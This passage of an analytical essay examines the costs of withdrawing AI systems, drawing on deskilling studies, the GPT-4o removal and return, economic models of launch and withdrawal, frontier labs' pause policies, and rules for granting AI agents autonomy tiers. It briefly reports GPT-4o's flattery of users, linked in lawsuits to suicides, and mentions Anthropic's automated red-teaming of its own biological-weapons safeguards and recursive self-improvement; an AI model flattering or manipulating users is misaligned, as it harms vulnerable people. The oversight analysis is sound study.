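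The low rate on AI days could equally mean that something else had changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, and adenomas are less common in younger people. The team adjusted for age, but Zhou thinks other differences between the patients probably remain. She also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find.

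The Polish clinics never withdrew the software, so their results cannot show what happens after a complete withdrawal. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that correlates with the adenoma rate and needs no laboratory analysis.

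| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group of doctors did detectably worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had it, but after adjustment for differences between patients, almost none of that gain remained once it was removed.

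The trial is too small to settle the matter. For the experienced doctors, who are more comparable to those in Poland, the odds ratio between the last phase and the first has a 95 per cent interval of 0.76 to 1.12. This excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69 but is consistent with a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss, and some of them performed very few examinations in the last phase.

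Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect on the Polish doctors may wear off some time after the AI is removed. If so, a clinic that tests its doctors on occasional AI-free days will overestimate the long-term harm of giving up the software. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after exposure to AI. Some hospitals also drop such tools without difficulty. Zhou's department tried one for three months, saw no significant improvement and stopped using it.

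### Pupils who lose access to a chatbot

Experienced doctors can lose a skill, and pupils may never acquire one if a chatbot does their exercises. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand pupils different kinds of help with mathematics. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions.

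Some classes practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but was instructed to give pupils hints instead of the solution, to protect their learning. A control group practised without AI. All pupils then took an exam on similar problems without AI.

During practice, pupils using GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than the control group, and those using GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the control group. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils had used GPT Base, the unrestricted chatbot, as a "crutch".

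Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data and confirmed the estimates, but found the evidence for harm much weaker than it first appeared. The experiment assigned whole classes to each kind of help, so the relevant sample is 44 classes and not a thousand pupils. Only 13 classes used GPT Base, and in six of these the teacher had no class in another group for comparison. On a scale of 100 points, the two versions compare with the control group as follows:

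| | During practice | In the exam without AI | 95% interval for the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | +13.7 | −5.4 | −12.4 to +1.5 |
| GPT Tutor | +36.1 | −0.4 | −4.2 to +3.3 |

With statistical methods suited to so few classes, a difference as large as the one for GPT Base would occur about 11 per cent of the time even if the chatbot had no effect on the exam. If the analysis does not adjust for differences between teachers, the estimated loss shrinks to 2 points. Unrestricted access may still have harmed learning, but this experiment does not show that it did.

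There is good evidence both that pupils gained during practice and that the gains did not carry over to the exam. Pupils with GPT Tutor scored 36 points more than the control group while they had it, but the interval for the exam rules out a benefit of more than about 3 points. A school that judged the tutor by practice grades would greatly overestimate how much pupils kept. Because the exam took place only minutes after practice, the study cannot show whether any disadvantage would have lasted or how quickly pupils could have caught up.

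### Developers during Italy's ChatGPT ban

When Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in spring 2023, many software developers there lost access overnight. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the public activity of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a platform for sharing code, in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two business days of the ban, Italian developers were about half as likely as before to publish a release (a finished version of a program), but their activity then returned to normal. Searches for tools to bypass internet blocks increased, and Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that developers had lost time setting them up.

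This widely quoted result is narrower than it sounds. Developers published releases on only 2.4 per cent of days to begin with, the drop appeared only among users who named an employer or other organisation, and their total activity on GitHub did not change detectably.

The two economists have since replaced the paper with a larger one with a different conclusion. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used data on more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. They found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers, and only a small decrease in routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers became more productive. They were about 10 per cent more likely to produce any output in the first two business days, but the effect then shrank. A possible explanation is that beginners had been losing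 time to errors in ChatGPT's code that they found hard to detect.

Both versions are evidence against lasting dependence. If developers had become unable to work without ChatGPT, their output should have fallen and stayed low until the ban ended four weeks later. Output recovered within days in the first paper and did not fall overall in the second.

But Italy's ChatGPT ban was a mild test of withdrawal. ChatGPT had been available for only four months, which left little time for users' skills to decay. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant based on similar technology, still worked in Italy, and developers could reach ChatGPT by disguising their location. The second paper covers only the first four working days of the ban. AI systems now write much more code than in 2023, so a similar ban might have a different effect today.

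### Work reorganised around a model

A withdrawal can harm an organisation even if its staff have lost no skills. Suppose a company receives 1,000 customer enquiries a day, and 20 employees answer 50 each. It then adopts an AI model that can handle 500 a day and keeps only 12 employees, for a total capacity of 1,100. If the model is withdrawn for 18 days, the employees can answer only 600 enquiries a day, and the backlog grows to 7,200. After the model returns, the company can clear only 100 enquiries a day from the backlog, so it needs another 72 days to catch up. The disruption lasts 90 days in total, five times as long as the outage.

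Something like this may have happened in June 2026, when Anthropic shut off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US government order. Ashish Tandon, who runs the Indian security company Indusface, told NDTV that teams lost access overnight without warning. Chandrakant Agrawal of the software company AppSquadz warned that such a shutdown can disrupt business processes that companies have redesigned around AI. According to NDTV, Indian IT companies may be especially exposed because many of the services they sell abroad rely on models from a few American companies.

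These are opinions, and researchers do not appear to have published any measurement of the output businesses lost. The executives are probably describing dependence on AI in general more than on Fable 5, which had been on the market for only three days. Few companies could have rebuilt a process around it in that time. The order did not cover Anthropic's older models, so many customers could go back to the model they had used the week before, much as ChatGPT users did after the rollback of a GPT-4o update in April 2025. The suspension shows how suddenly access can end, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if companies lost a model they had used for two years.

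The outage changed how some customers prepare. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security says in IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?* that many organisations now plan better than ever. A company that relied on one model might combine several, including older ones and open-weight ones it can run on its own computers. Agrawal recommends putting a layer of software between a company's applications and the model, so that engineers can replace the model without rewriting everything else.

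If customers follow this advice, they will lose less in a second withdrawal than in the first. An outage can therefore make later withdrawals easier, even though growing use tends to make them harder. The number of companies that have made these changes is unknown, and a consultant who sells such planning has an interest in reporting strong demand.

### The return of GPT-4o

Users can also resist a withdrawal because they are attached to a particular model. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT menu for most users. OpenAI wanted to replace a confusing list of older models with a single new system, and was not responding to an incident. Developers could still use GPT-4o in their own software.

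Many users protested against the removal of GPT-4o. Some had built creative or professional routines around it, while others missed its warm manner and compared the loss to losing a friend. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers would be able to use the model again, and within a week it was back in their menu. He acknowledged that suddenly removing models people depended on for their work had been a mistake, and promised plenty of notice before any future retirement.

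OpenAI brought GPT-4o back because the protest showed that the company would lose more goodwill by removing it than it had expected a day earlier, not because of new evidence about the model's safety. The episode fits the pattern "easy in, hard to withdraw", but OpenAI gave up little by reversing a product decision. This case doesn't show whether it would also have given in if it had withdrawn GPT-4o because of a serious danger.

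Users of the free version did not get GPT-4o back when the model was restored. The quality that many people missed was also related to the flattery that had caused trouble in April, after an update. By the end of 2025, several families had sued OpenAI, claiming that long conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides. If those claims are correct, users' strong attachment to a model can be a warning sign as well as a reason to restore it.

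On 13 February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, 15 days after announcing the date. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day, and that the feedback from August had helped it make newer models warmer and add options for adjusting their personality. Some users protested again, but this time the company did not reverse the decision.

The 0.1 per cent figure understates how much the model mattered to those who could use it. Only paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o, so if 5 per cent of users paid, for example, 2 per cent of subscribers would have been using it. They also had to select it deliberately, because newer models were the default. Even so, six months of overlap had given most people time to switch. Both removals took the same model from the same product, but the second followed a period of adjustment that the first had made necessary.

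### What an exam algorithm left behind

An algorithm can continue to affect institutions after everyone has agreed to stop using it. In 2022 Upol Ehsan and three colleagues introduced the term "algorithmic imprint" for this in a paper of the same name. They studied the grading of A-levels, British school-leaving exams taken in more than 160 countries, focusing on Bangladesh.

The exams were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic, so teachers predicted a grade for each student and ranked the students in every subject. A statistical algorithm then adjusted the results, based partly on each school's results in earlier years. After protests in many countries, the authorities dropped the algorithm's grades and generally let students have the grades their teachers had predicted.

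Withdrawing the algorithm did not restore the situation that existed before it. Students still had no exam results. Their final grades were now the predictions that teachers had produced as data for the algorithm, and nobody had designed that part of the procedure for this purpose. A student who had lost a university place because of the algorithm's grade did not automatically get it back when the grade changed.

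Ehsan and colleagues spent more than a year with the affected community in Bangladesh and conducted 47 interviews there. They trace the imprint in the infrastructure of schools and exam boards, in social relationships, and in individual lives. They also argue that people in Bangladesh bore the consequences of a system that British institutions had designed without them in mind.

Interviews like these are a good way to learn how harm persists, but they cannot show how much of it the algorithm caused, because the pandemic and the cancelled exams would have disrupted students' plans under any grading method. The algorithm was also a simple statistical procedure that the authorities used once, so the case provides little evidence of how deeply an AI system might affect an institution over several years.

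Path dependence is a useful concept for planning a withdrawal. An organisation that stops using a system to screen job applicants, for example, may still have a shortlist that the system produced, staff who have learned to trust its categories, and forms that collect only the information the system needed. If the organisation switches off the software but keeps the shortlist, the rejected applicants gain nothing. To help them, it would have to identify the decisions the system influenced and have a person review them.

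## Switching costs, competition and company commitments

Withdrawing an AI system disrupts its users and loses the company revenue. The company may also have to compensate customers, and may lose some of them for good. Because of these consequences, a company can reasonably keep a system running on evidence that would not have justified launching it.

### The gap between launching and withdrawing

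Suppose it costs 20 units to launch a system and 30 to withdraw it. Each period the system runs, it produces a net benefit b, equal to its value minus its running costs and the harm the company expects it to cause. If b never changes and the company discounts at 10 per cent a period, the present value of all future benefits is b/0.1.

Launching is worthwhile if b/0.1 exceeds the launch cost of 20 units, so b must be above 2. Withdrawing is worthwhile only if continuing would lose more than the withdrawal cost of 30 units, so b must be below −3. Between −3 and 2, the company should leave things as they are. If b is −1, for example, launching would lose 30 units, 20 for the launch and 10 from running the system. Once the system is running, keeping it loses 10 units and withdrawing it loses 30.

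The same gap means the company needs evidence of a higher risk to withdraw a system than to decide against launching it. Suppose the system brings in 10 units a period before any harm, and an incident does 100 units of harm. If the chance of an incident in each period is q, then b = 10 − 100q. The company launches if q is below 8 per cent and withdraws if q is above 13 per cent. If it estimates q at 10 per cent, it would refuse to launch a new system but keep an identical one already running. The 20 units spent on the launch play no part in the decision to withdraw, so this is not the sunk-cost fallacy of continuing with a project because of past spending on it.

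### Why uncertainty widens the gap

Because b changes over time, companies are slower both to launch and to withdraw, as Dixit's model of market entry and exit explains (see the opening section). A company that has not launched can wait to see whether b stays high, and so avoid paying for a launch it soon regrets. A company losing money on a running system can wait for b to recover, which may save it the cost of withdrawing and relaunching. In *Investment and Hysteresis*, Dixit (1992) compares such investments to financial options and observes that firms invest only once the price is well above their long-run average cost, then stay in business for long periods despite operating losses.

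A simplified version of his model gives figures for the example. Let b move up and down at random without a trend, and let σ be the standard deviation of its change over one period. With a discount rate r, a launch cost k and a withdrawal cost l, the two triggers are

r(k − l)/2 ± h

where h is the solution of

h − tanh(λh)/λ = r(k + l)/2, with λ = √(2r)/σ

and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. As σ approaches zero, h approaches 2.5 and the triggers return to 2 and −3.

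| Typical change in b per period (σ) | Launch if b is above | Withdraw if b is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | −3.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | −4.1 |
| 1 | 4.2 | −5.2 |
| 2 | 6.0 | −7.0 |

By this reasoning, an incident that makes a system's future harder to predict gives the company a reason to keep the system longer. But the model assumes that the company can recover from any losses it suffers while waiting, which is false if the harm is irreversible.

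Suppose a system is worth 100 units if it is sound, but has a 10 per cent chance of a flaw that makes it worthless and does 500 units of permanent harm before anyone can stop it. Launching now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500, or 40 units, so it would pass a simple cost-benefit test. But if another year of testing would reveal the flaw, the company could wait and launch only if the system is sound. At a 10 per cent discount rate, waiting is worth 0.9 × 100/1.1, or about 82 units, ignoring the cost of the tests. If the company could stop a flawed system after only 50 units of harm, launching now would be worth 85 units, slightly more than waiting.

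Waiting helps only if it produces information, and it produces none about faults that appear only in use. If a system that is already running could cause harm that the company cannot undo, the argument for keeping it running becomes an argument for pausing it, because the company can end a pause later.

Theory doesn't always predict that companies will continue projects for too long. *'Reverse Hysteresis'* (Weeds, 1999) models a firm that invests in a research project with an unpredictable outcome. The firm starts late, as in Dixit's model, but may abandon the project early, sometimes while it still expects a profit. This model may fit a training run or an experimental feature better than a product with established customers.

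### Costs to the company and harm to others

The calculations so far assume that the company bears all the harm its system does. In practice, it bears its own lost revenue, refunds and damaged reputation, while much of the harm from, say, a cyberattack falls on people who never used the system. If the company bears only a share s of the harm, its own net benefit is 10 − 100sq, and its triggers change:

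| Share of harm the company bears | Launches if risk is below | Withdraws if risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8% | 13% |
| 50% | 16% | 26% |
| 20% | 40% | 65% |

Both triggers rise, and the gap between them grows from 5 to 25 percentage points. At a risk of 20 per cent, a company that bears half the harm would not launch the system, but would keep it if it were already running. If the company bore all the harm, it would withdraw the system once the risk reached 13 per cent.

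Fines and legal liability raise the share of an incident's cost that the company bears. That share can exceed 100 per cent if the company loses more from bad publicity than the victims lost from the incident, and the company may then withdraw a system too readily.

Withdrawing a system can cause different losses for the company and for society. When subscribers move to a rival, the company loses their payments but the rival gains them. If such transfers make up 20 of the 30 units, society loses only 10, and the risk that justifies withdrawal falls from 13 to 11 per cent. Disruption to customers, however, adds to society's loss. A company that ignores the backlog a hospital faces after losing a system will underestimate that loss.

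### How rivals change the decision

Suppose two companies run similar systems and each faces a risk of 15 per cent, so b is −5 and keeping the system loses 50 units in the long run. If both withdraw, each loses 30. If only one withdraws, it loses 60, because many of its customers switch to the other company and stay there. The result for one company depends on what the other does:

| | Rival withdraws | Rival keeps running |
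|---|---|---|
| Company withdraws | −30 | −60 |
| Company keeps running but gains no users | −50 | −50 |
| Company keeps running and gains the rival's users | −20 | −50 |

If neither company would gain users when the other withdraws its system, each does best by doing what the other does, and a credible promise is enough to get both to withdraw. If a company would gain users worth 30 units when its rival withdraws, it does better by keeping its system running whatever the rival does. Both companies then continue and lose 50 units each, although each would lose only 30 if both withdrew. Getting both to withdraw in this case requires someone to enforce an agreement.

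A withdrawal also reduces harm less if users switch to a rival's system. If 80 per cent of them move to an equally risky system, the withdrawal prevents only 20 per cent of the harm. If they move to one that is twice as risky, total harm rises by 60 per cent. This can be a sound argument for keeping a system available, but every company can use it, and each has an interest in judging its rivals' safeguards harshly.

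Competition can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that a company that races ahead to set a good example leads its rivals to race too. Amodei's evidence is his own recruiting experience, and he does not measure the size of either effect.

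### Anthropic's pause pledge

The original 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, included a promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the promise also covered deployment.

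Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) repeats the company's reasoning, which is that total risk depends on every developer. If one developer pauses and the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. The developer that paused also falls behind and can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could therefore become less safe than if nobody had paused. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic also wanted to replace an on-or-off trigger with more flexible responses. It adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

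In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outside observers considered this a broken commitment. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything, and he asks why other companies should promise to pause if Anthropic cannot. Two companies can rely on promises to withdraw together only if each believes the other, and a company that has dropped one pledge will find it harder to make the next one credible.

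Anthropic's argument is a good reason not to promise a pause regardless of what rivals do, but a developer could still promise one under certain conditions. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, had not yet arisen. It changed the rule because it expected the rule to become harmful.

### What the policies of three companies require

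Anthropic replaced the old promise with conditional ones that apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that have dramatically sped up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

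Neither promise applies when a close rival has weak safeguards, so Anthropic is free to continue in that situation, which is the one its argument for changing the policy describes. Anthropic also expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. In April, it clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but this does not oblige it to pause.

A delay while Anthropic is in the lead can end either when the company makes its safety argument or when it loses its lead. If it loses its lead, work may resume even though the model is just as dangerous as when the delay began.

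The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally decide whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' systems already pose, which is the argument that competition makes most tempting.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie more of their requirements to a model's capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability in areas such as hacking or biology, and also during development for a model at the "Critical" level. As of 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels and calls for a response plan when tests suggest that a model may soon reach one.

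| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company restricts or delays | Anthropic leads clearly, or all its competitors are demonstrably safe | The model is High or Critical and lacks adequate safeguards | The model reaches a critical level before protections are ready |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes also board and trust | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance councils |
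| What allows work to continue | A strong safety argument, protections that match competitors', or loss of the lead | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | A safety case that the responsible council accepts |
| Role of competitors | They determine which promise applies | OpenAI may relax a requirement if a rival releases a comparable model without similar safeguards | Adoption of the framework may depend on what others adopt |

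All three policies give some weight to competitors' behaviour. If one company releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, another may relax its own requirements, which gives a third a reason to do the same. OpenAI's framework limits this by requiring the company to confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Only Anthropic's policy, which promises to match rivals, obliges the company to tighten its rules again once they improve.

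The policies also mostly concern new and more capable models. They include little guidance on restoring a product that a company has withdrawn after an incident. When OpenAI and Anthropic decided to resume work in August and September 2026, each relied on conditions it set at the time.

On 19 October, Anthropic revised its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public, non-binding goals. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company now plans to propose a policy framework on the pace of research, because rules against deploying dangerous models may not be enough. The revision also removed a completed goal. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its own biological-weapons safeguards.

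### Pausing together

If a company would lose too much by pausing alone, companies could agree to pause at the same time. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, sets out an early plan for this. Under this plan, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and when a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work. They then study the capability, add safety measures, and resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

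Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the plan. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with each other to pause, or let one auditor test all their models and pause if any model fails. A law could instead require the tests and the pause.

They identify antitrust law as a particular obstacle. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, and an agreement to pause does that even when the motive is safety. A shared auditor may not solve the problem, because rivals can also collude through a common partner. Companies that each decide independently to pause after seeing the same test results face less legal risk, but none of them has committed to pausing. A legal requirement to pause would largely avoid the conflict, but it would take time to pass and bind only companies within its jurisdiction.

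A pause also has to be verifiable. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that a credible slowdown would need several leading laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another (Quartz, 2026). It called training runs "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and warned that whoever continued could inherit the lead, as in the case in the table above where the remaining company gains the rival's users. Withdrawing a public product is much easier to verify than a pause in training because any customer can see whether the product still works, although outsiders cannot see whether the company still uses the same model internally.

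In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading laboratories, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Critics quoted in The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) suspected that the industry was trying to shape regulation in its favour, and thought the signatories naive about China. They also objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves. This last objection is strong if each company would stop once it trusted the others to do the same, but much weaker if each would gain by continuing while the others stopped.

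Amodei's plan of September 2026 went further than Alaga and Schuett's 2023 proposal. It called for embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-like access who could in principle confirm that a pause is real. It also called for governments to help set the pace of development, which would reduce the antitrust problem, and to seek cooperation with China. Alaga and Schuett wanted companies to stop after a model failed a test, while Amodei's plan would slow development even if no model had failed one. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but at the end of November the rest of Amodei's domestic programme was still an outline for possible legislation.

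### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, without waiting for its rivals to slow down. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It is also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

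According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, and Amodei called the delays costly. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes the pause as a hold on some newer models until the classifiers that detect misuse improve.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts, and that the company alone decides when its preparations are good enough. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale in October. That makes the delay itself more believable, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures could slow it relative to its competitors and cost it revenue.

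Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent after the announcement, but this is poor evidence that investors welcome caution. The stock was joining several global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy it.

The delay weakens the claim that a single company cannot slow down at all. It is much weaker evidence about whether a company can withdraw a model already in use, because it affected a model that did not yet exist and others that the public had never used. Anthropic had released updated versions of Fable and Mythos three weeks earlier, and these stayed on sale. A company that delays a launch gives up future income, but it does not have to break contracts or send existing customers to a rival.

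Anthropic also introduced an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. This is a first step against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. Safety and security work is exempt, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. Amodei wants legislation to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

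Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and argues that the company should stop altogether. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improvement would need six more generations of models after it takes off. Waiting 14 days in each generation would then add at most 84 days, while the proposed legal requirement would add between 360 and 540.

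### Making withdrawal cheaper

High switching costs can keep risky systems running, so companies can try to lower those costs in advance. If preparation reduces the cost of withdrawal from 30 to 10 units in the earlier model, with σ equal to 1, the company withdraws when b falls below −3.1 instead of −5.2. It also launches slightly sooner, when b rises above 4.1 instead of 4.2, because a mistaken launch is easier to reverse.

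Contracts can give a developer the right to suspend a system for safety reasons without paying compensation. O'Brien and colleagues recommended such terms in 2023. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the company's policy, and could use these reviews to remove guarantees that would make a withdrawal too expensive. But a right to suspend moves part of the cost of a suspension to customers, who may ask for a lower price or choose a supplier that promises uninterrupted service. It also does nothing for people outside the contract whom the system might harm.

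A fallback model lets customers keep working when a model is withdrawn. If the fallback comes from the same company, customers have less reason to switch to a rival. However, as with a rollback, it may have the same fault as the withdrawn model. A competitor's model is less likely to share the fault, but customers who use it may find that they prefer the competitor.

Storing old versions is cheap and provides a fallback, but keeping one ready for use costs more. Attackers may have found new ways past an old version's safeguards since it was last in service, so a version that was safe enough a year ago may need repairs before it can be redeployed.

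Companies could also write resumption criteria in advance, specifying the tests a system must pass, who decides, and by when. A company might be more willing to pause if it knew how the pause could end, and would find it harder to lower the standard under commercial pressure. But nobody can design the right test for a fault that has not yet appeared. For future models, Anthropic has abandoned fixed lists of controls as "overly rigid" and asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is contained. Companies can adapt such an argument to any fault, but it leaves more to the judgement of people who benefit from resuming.

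A partial solution is to decide in advance who will make the decision, set a deadline and require outside review, then choose the tests once the fault is known. But the company can still rewrite its own criteria. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, although its board has to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Criteria in a contract or a law would be harder to change, even if they turned out to be wrong.

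## How to measure whether scope returns by a different path

Whether a system has fully returned depends partly on the measure used. When Claude Fable 5 came back in July 2026 with a stricter classifier, a count of users would have shown a complete return, but a count of finished coding tasks might not have.

### What to record

Four dates track a withdrawal: when the fault reached users, when somebody recognised it, when the company stopped it spreading, and when scope came back. The intervals between them are the times to detect, to contain and to restore. OpenAI took about three days to recognise the problem after it started releasing its faulty GPT-4o update, and a few more hours to contain much of it with a new system prompt.

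Researchers have begun to collect the earlier dates. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) covers 150 incidents in systems with several AI components, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies. Two researchers independently coded how each fault was detected, how long detection took and what caused the fault, but not the time to restoration.

Measuring how much scope has returned requires a separate figure for each dimension. If 90 per cent of users return, each is allowed 80 per cent of their former usage, and the system performs 70 per cent of its former tasks, multiplying these figures gives about 50 per cent. This single figure makes cases easier to compare, but it hides which dimension remains most restricted.

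New conditions are easier to list than to combine into a total. It helps to note when each one expires and whether similar systems that had no incident also had to meet it. For example, some of the government testing that Anthropic accepted in June 2026 would probably have happened without an incident.

Recurrence after an agent's return must be measured as a rate, because a smaller deployment has fewer incidents even if nobody has fixed the underlying problem. Suppose an agent causes 4 incidents in 100,000 sessions before a withdrawal and 1 in 20,000 after its return. The count has fallen by three quarters, but the rate has risen from 4 to 5 per 100,000. With so few incidents, that increase could easily be due to chance. Jarmak adds that failures discovered late must count against the original decision to widen an agent's authority, or the record will show that decision as a success.

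Counting recurrences from public databases is harder. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that some definitions of an incident include potential harm and others exclude it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on contributors, and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, which uses language models to sort news articles. The OECD monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so later coverage of an old incident can create a new entry and look like a recurrence. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a database that links each failure to a mechanism from a standard list of security risks for agents, if the list covers it. This makes it easier to tell a recurring fault from a new one.

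### The order test

A written rule for changing scope can be tested without an incident. If applying the rule to the same successes and failures in two different orders gives different final scopes, the rule is path-dependent.

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, contains a suitable rule. It gives an AI system one of four tiers of autonomy. Promotion takes at least 3 work cycles at tier 1, 5 at tier 2 and 8 at tier 3, without a critical error. A critical error leads to immediate demotion. Assume that each one costs a single tier and that the system meets all the other conditions for promotion. It starts at tier 2 and completes six cycles, five clean and one with a critical error:

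| Cycle with the error | Tier after each of the six cycles | Final tier | Further clean cycles needed for tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 11 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 2 | 13 |
| 4 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 14 |
| 5 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 15 |
| 6 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 2 | 2 | 13 |

The rule is path-dependent, since two of the six orders end at tier 1 and the others at tier 2. Someone who compared only an error in cycle 1 with one in cycle 6 would have missed this. A proper test therefore runs every order, or a large random sample if there are too many to run.

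The last column shows how long the effect could persist. If all later cycles are clean, every version of the system reaches tier 4 within 15 more cycles. Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, distinguishes outcome dependence, where history affects what happens in a given period, from equilibrium dependence, where it affects the long-run pattern. A process can have the first without the second, so the order test should have a second part, which adds the same further observations to every order and checks whether the gap closes. The gap does close under HAIF's rule, so an early error delays promotion but doesn't prevent it. *Modeling, Measuring, and Distinguishing Path Dependence, Outcome Dependence, and Outcome Independence* reserves the term path dependence for processes in which early conditions continue to matter, and HAIF's rule would not meet that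 stricter definition.

Rules that use a time window can also fail the test. Malik's network agents lose authority when their failure rate within a set period exceeds a threshold. Suppose two failures in any three consecutive tasks trigger demotion, and promotion takes more than six tasks. Two failures and four successes can occur in 15 orders, and the agent is demoted in 9 of them. A rule based only on the total number of failures would treat all 15 the same. The dependence on order may be justified here, as it may be in Chen's survival game.

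The test holds the observations fixed, but in a real deployment an early failure changes what the company sees afterwards, because an agent with less authority gets fewer or easier tasks, as in the earlier Beta example. The test therefore measures only the rule and may understate how much history affects the whole deployment. Where people decide case by case, researchers could instead give randomly chosen reviewers the same invented case file with the events in different orders.

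### Plotting scope against risk

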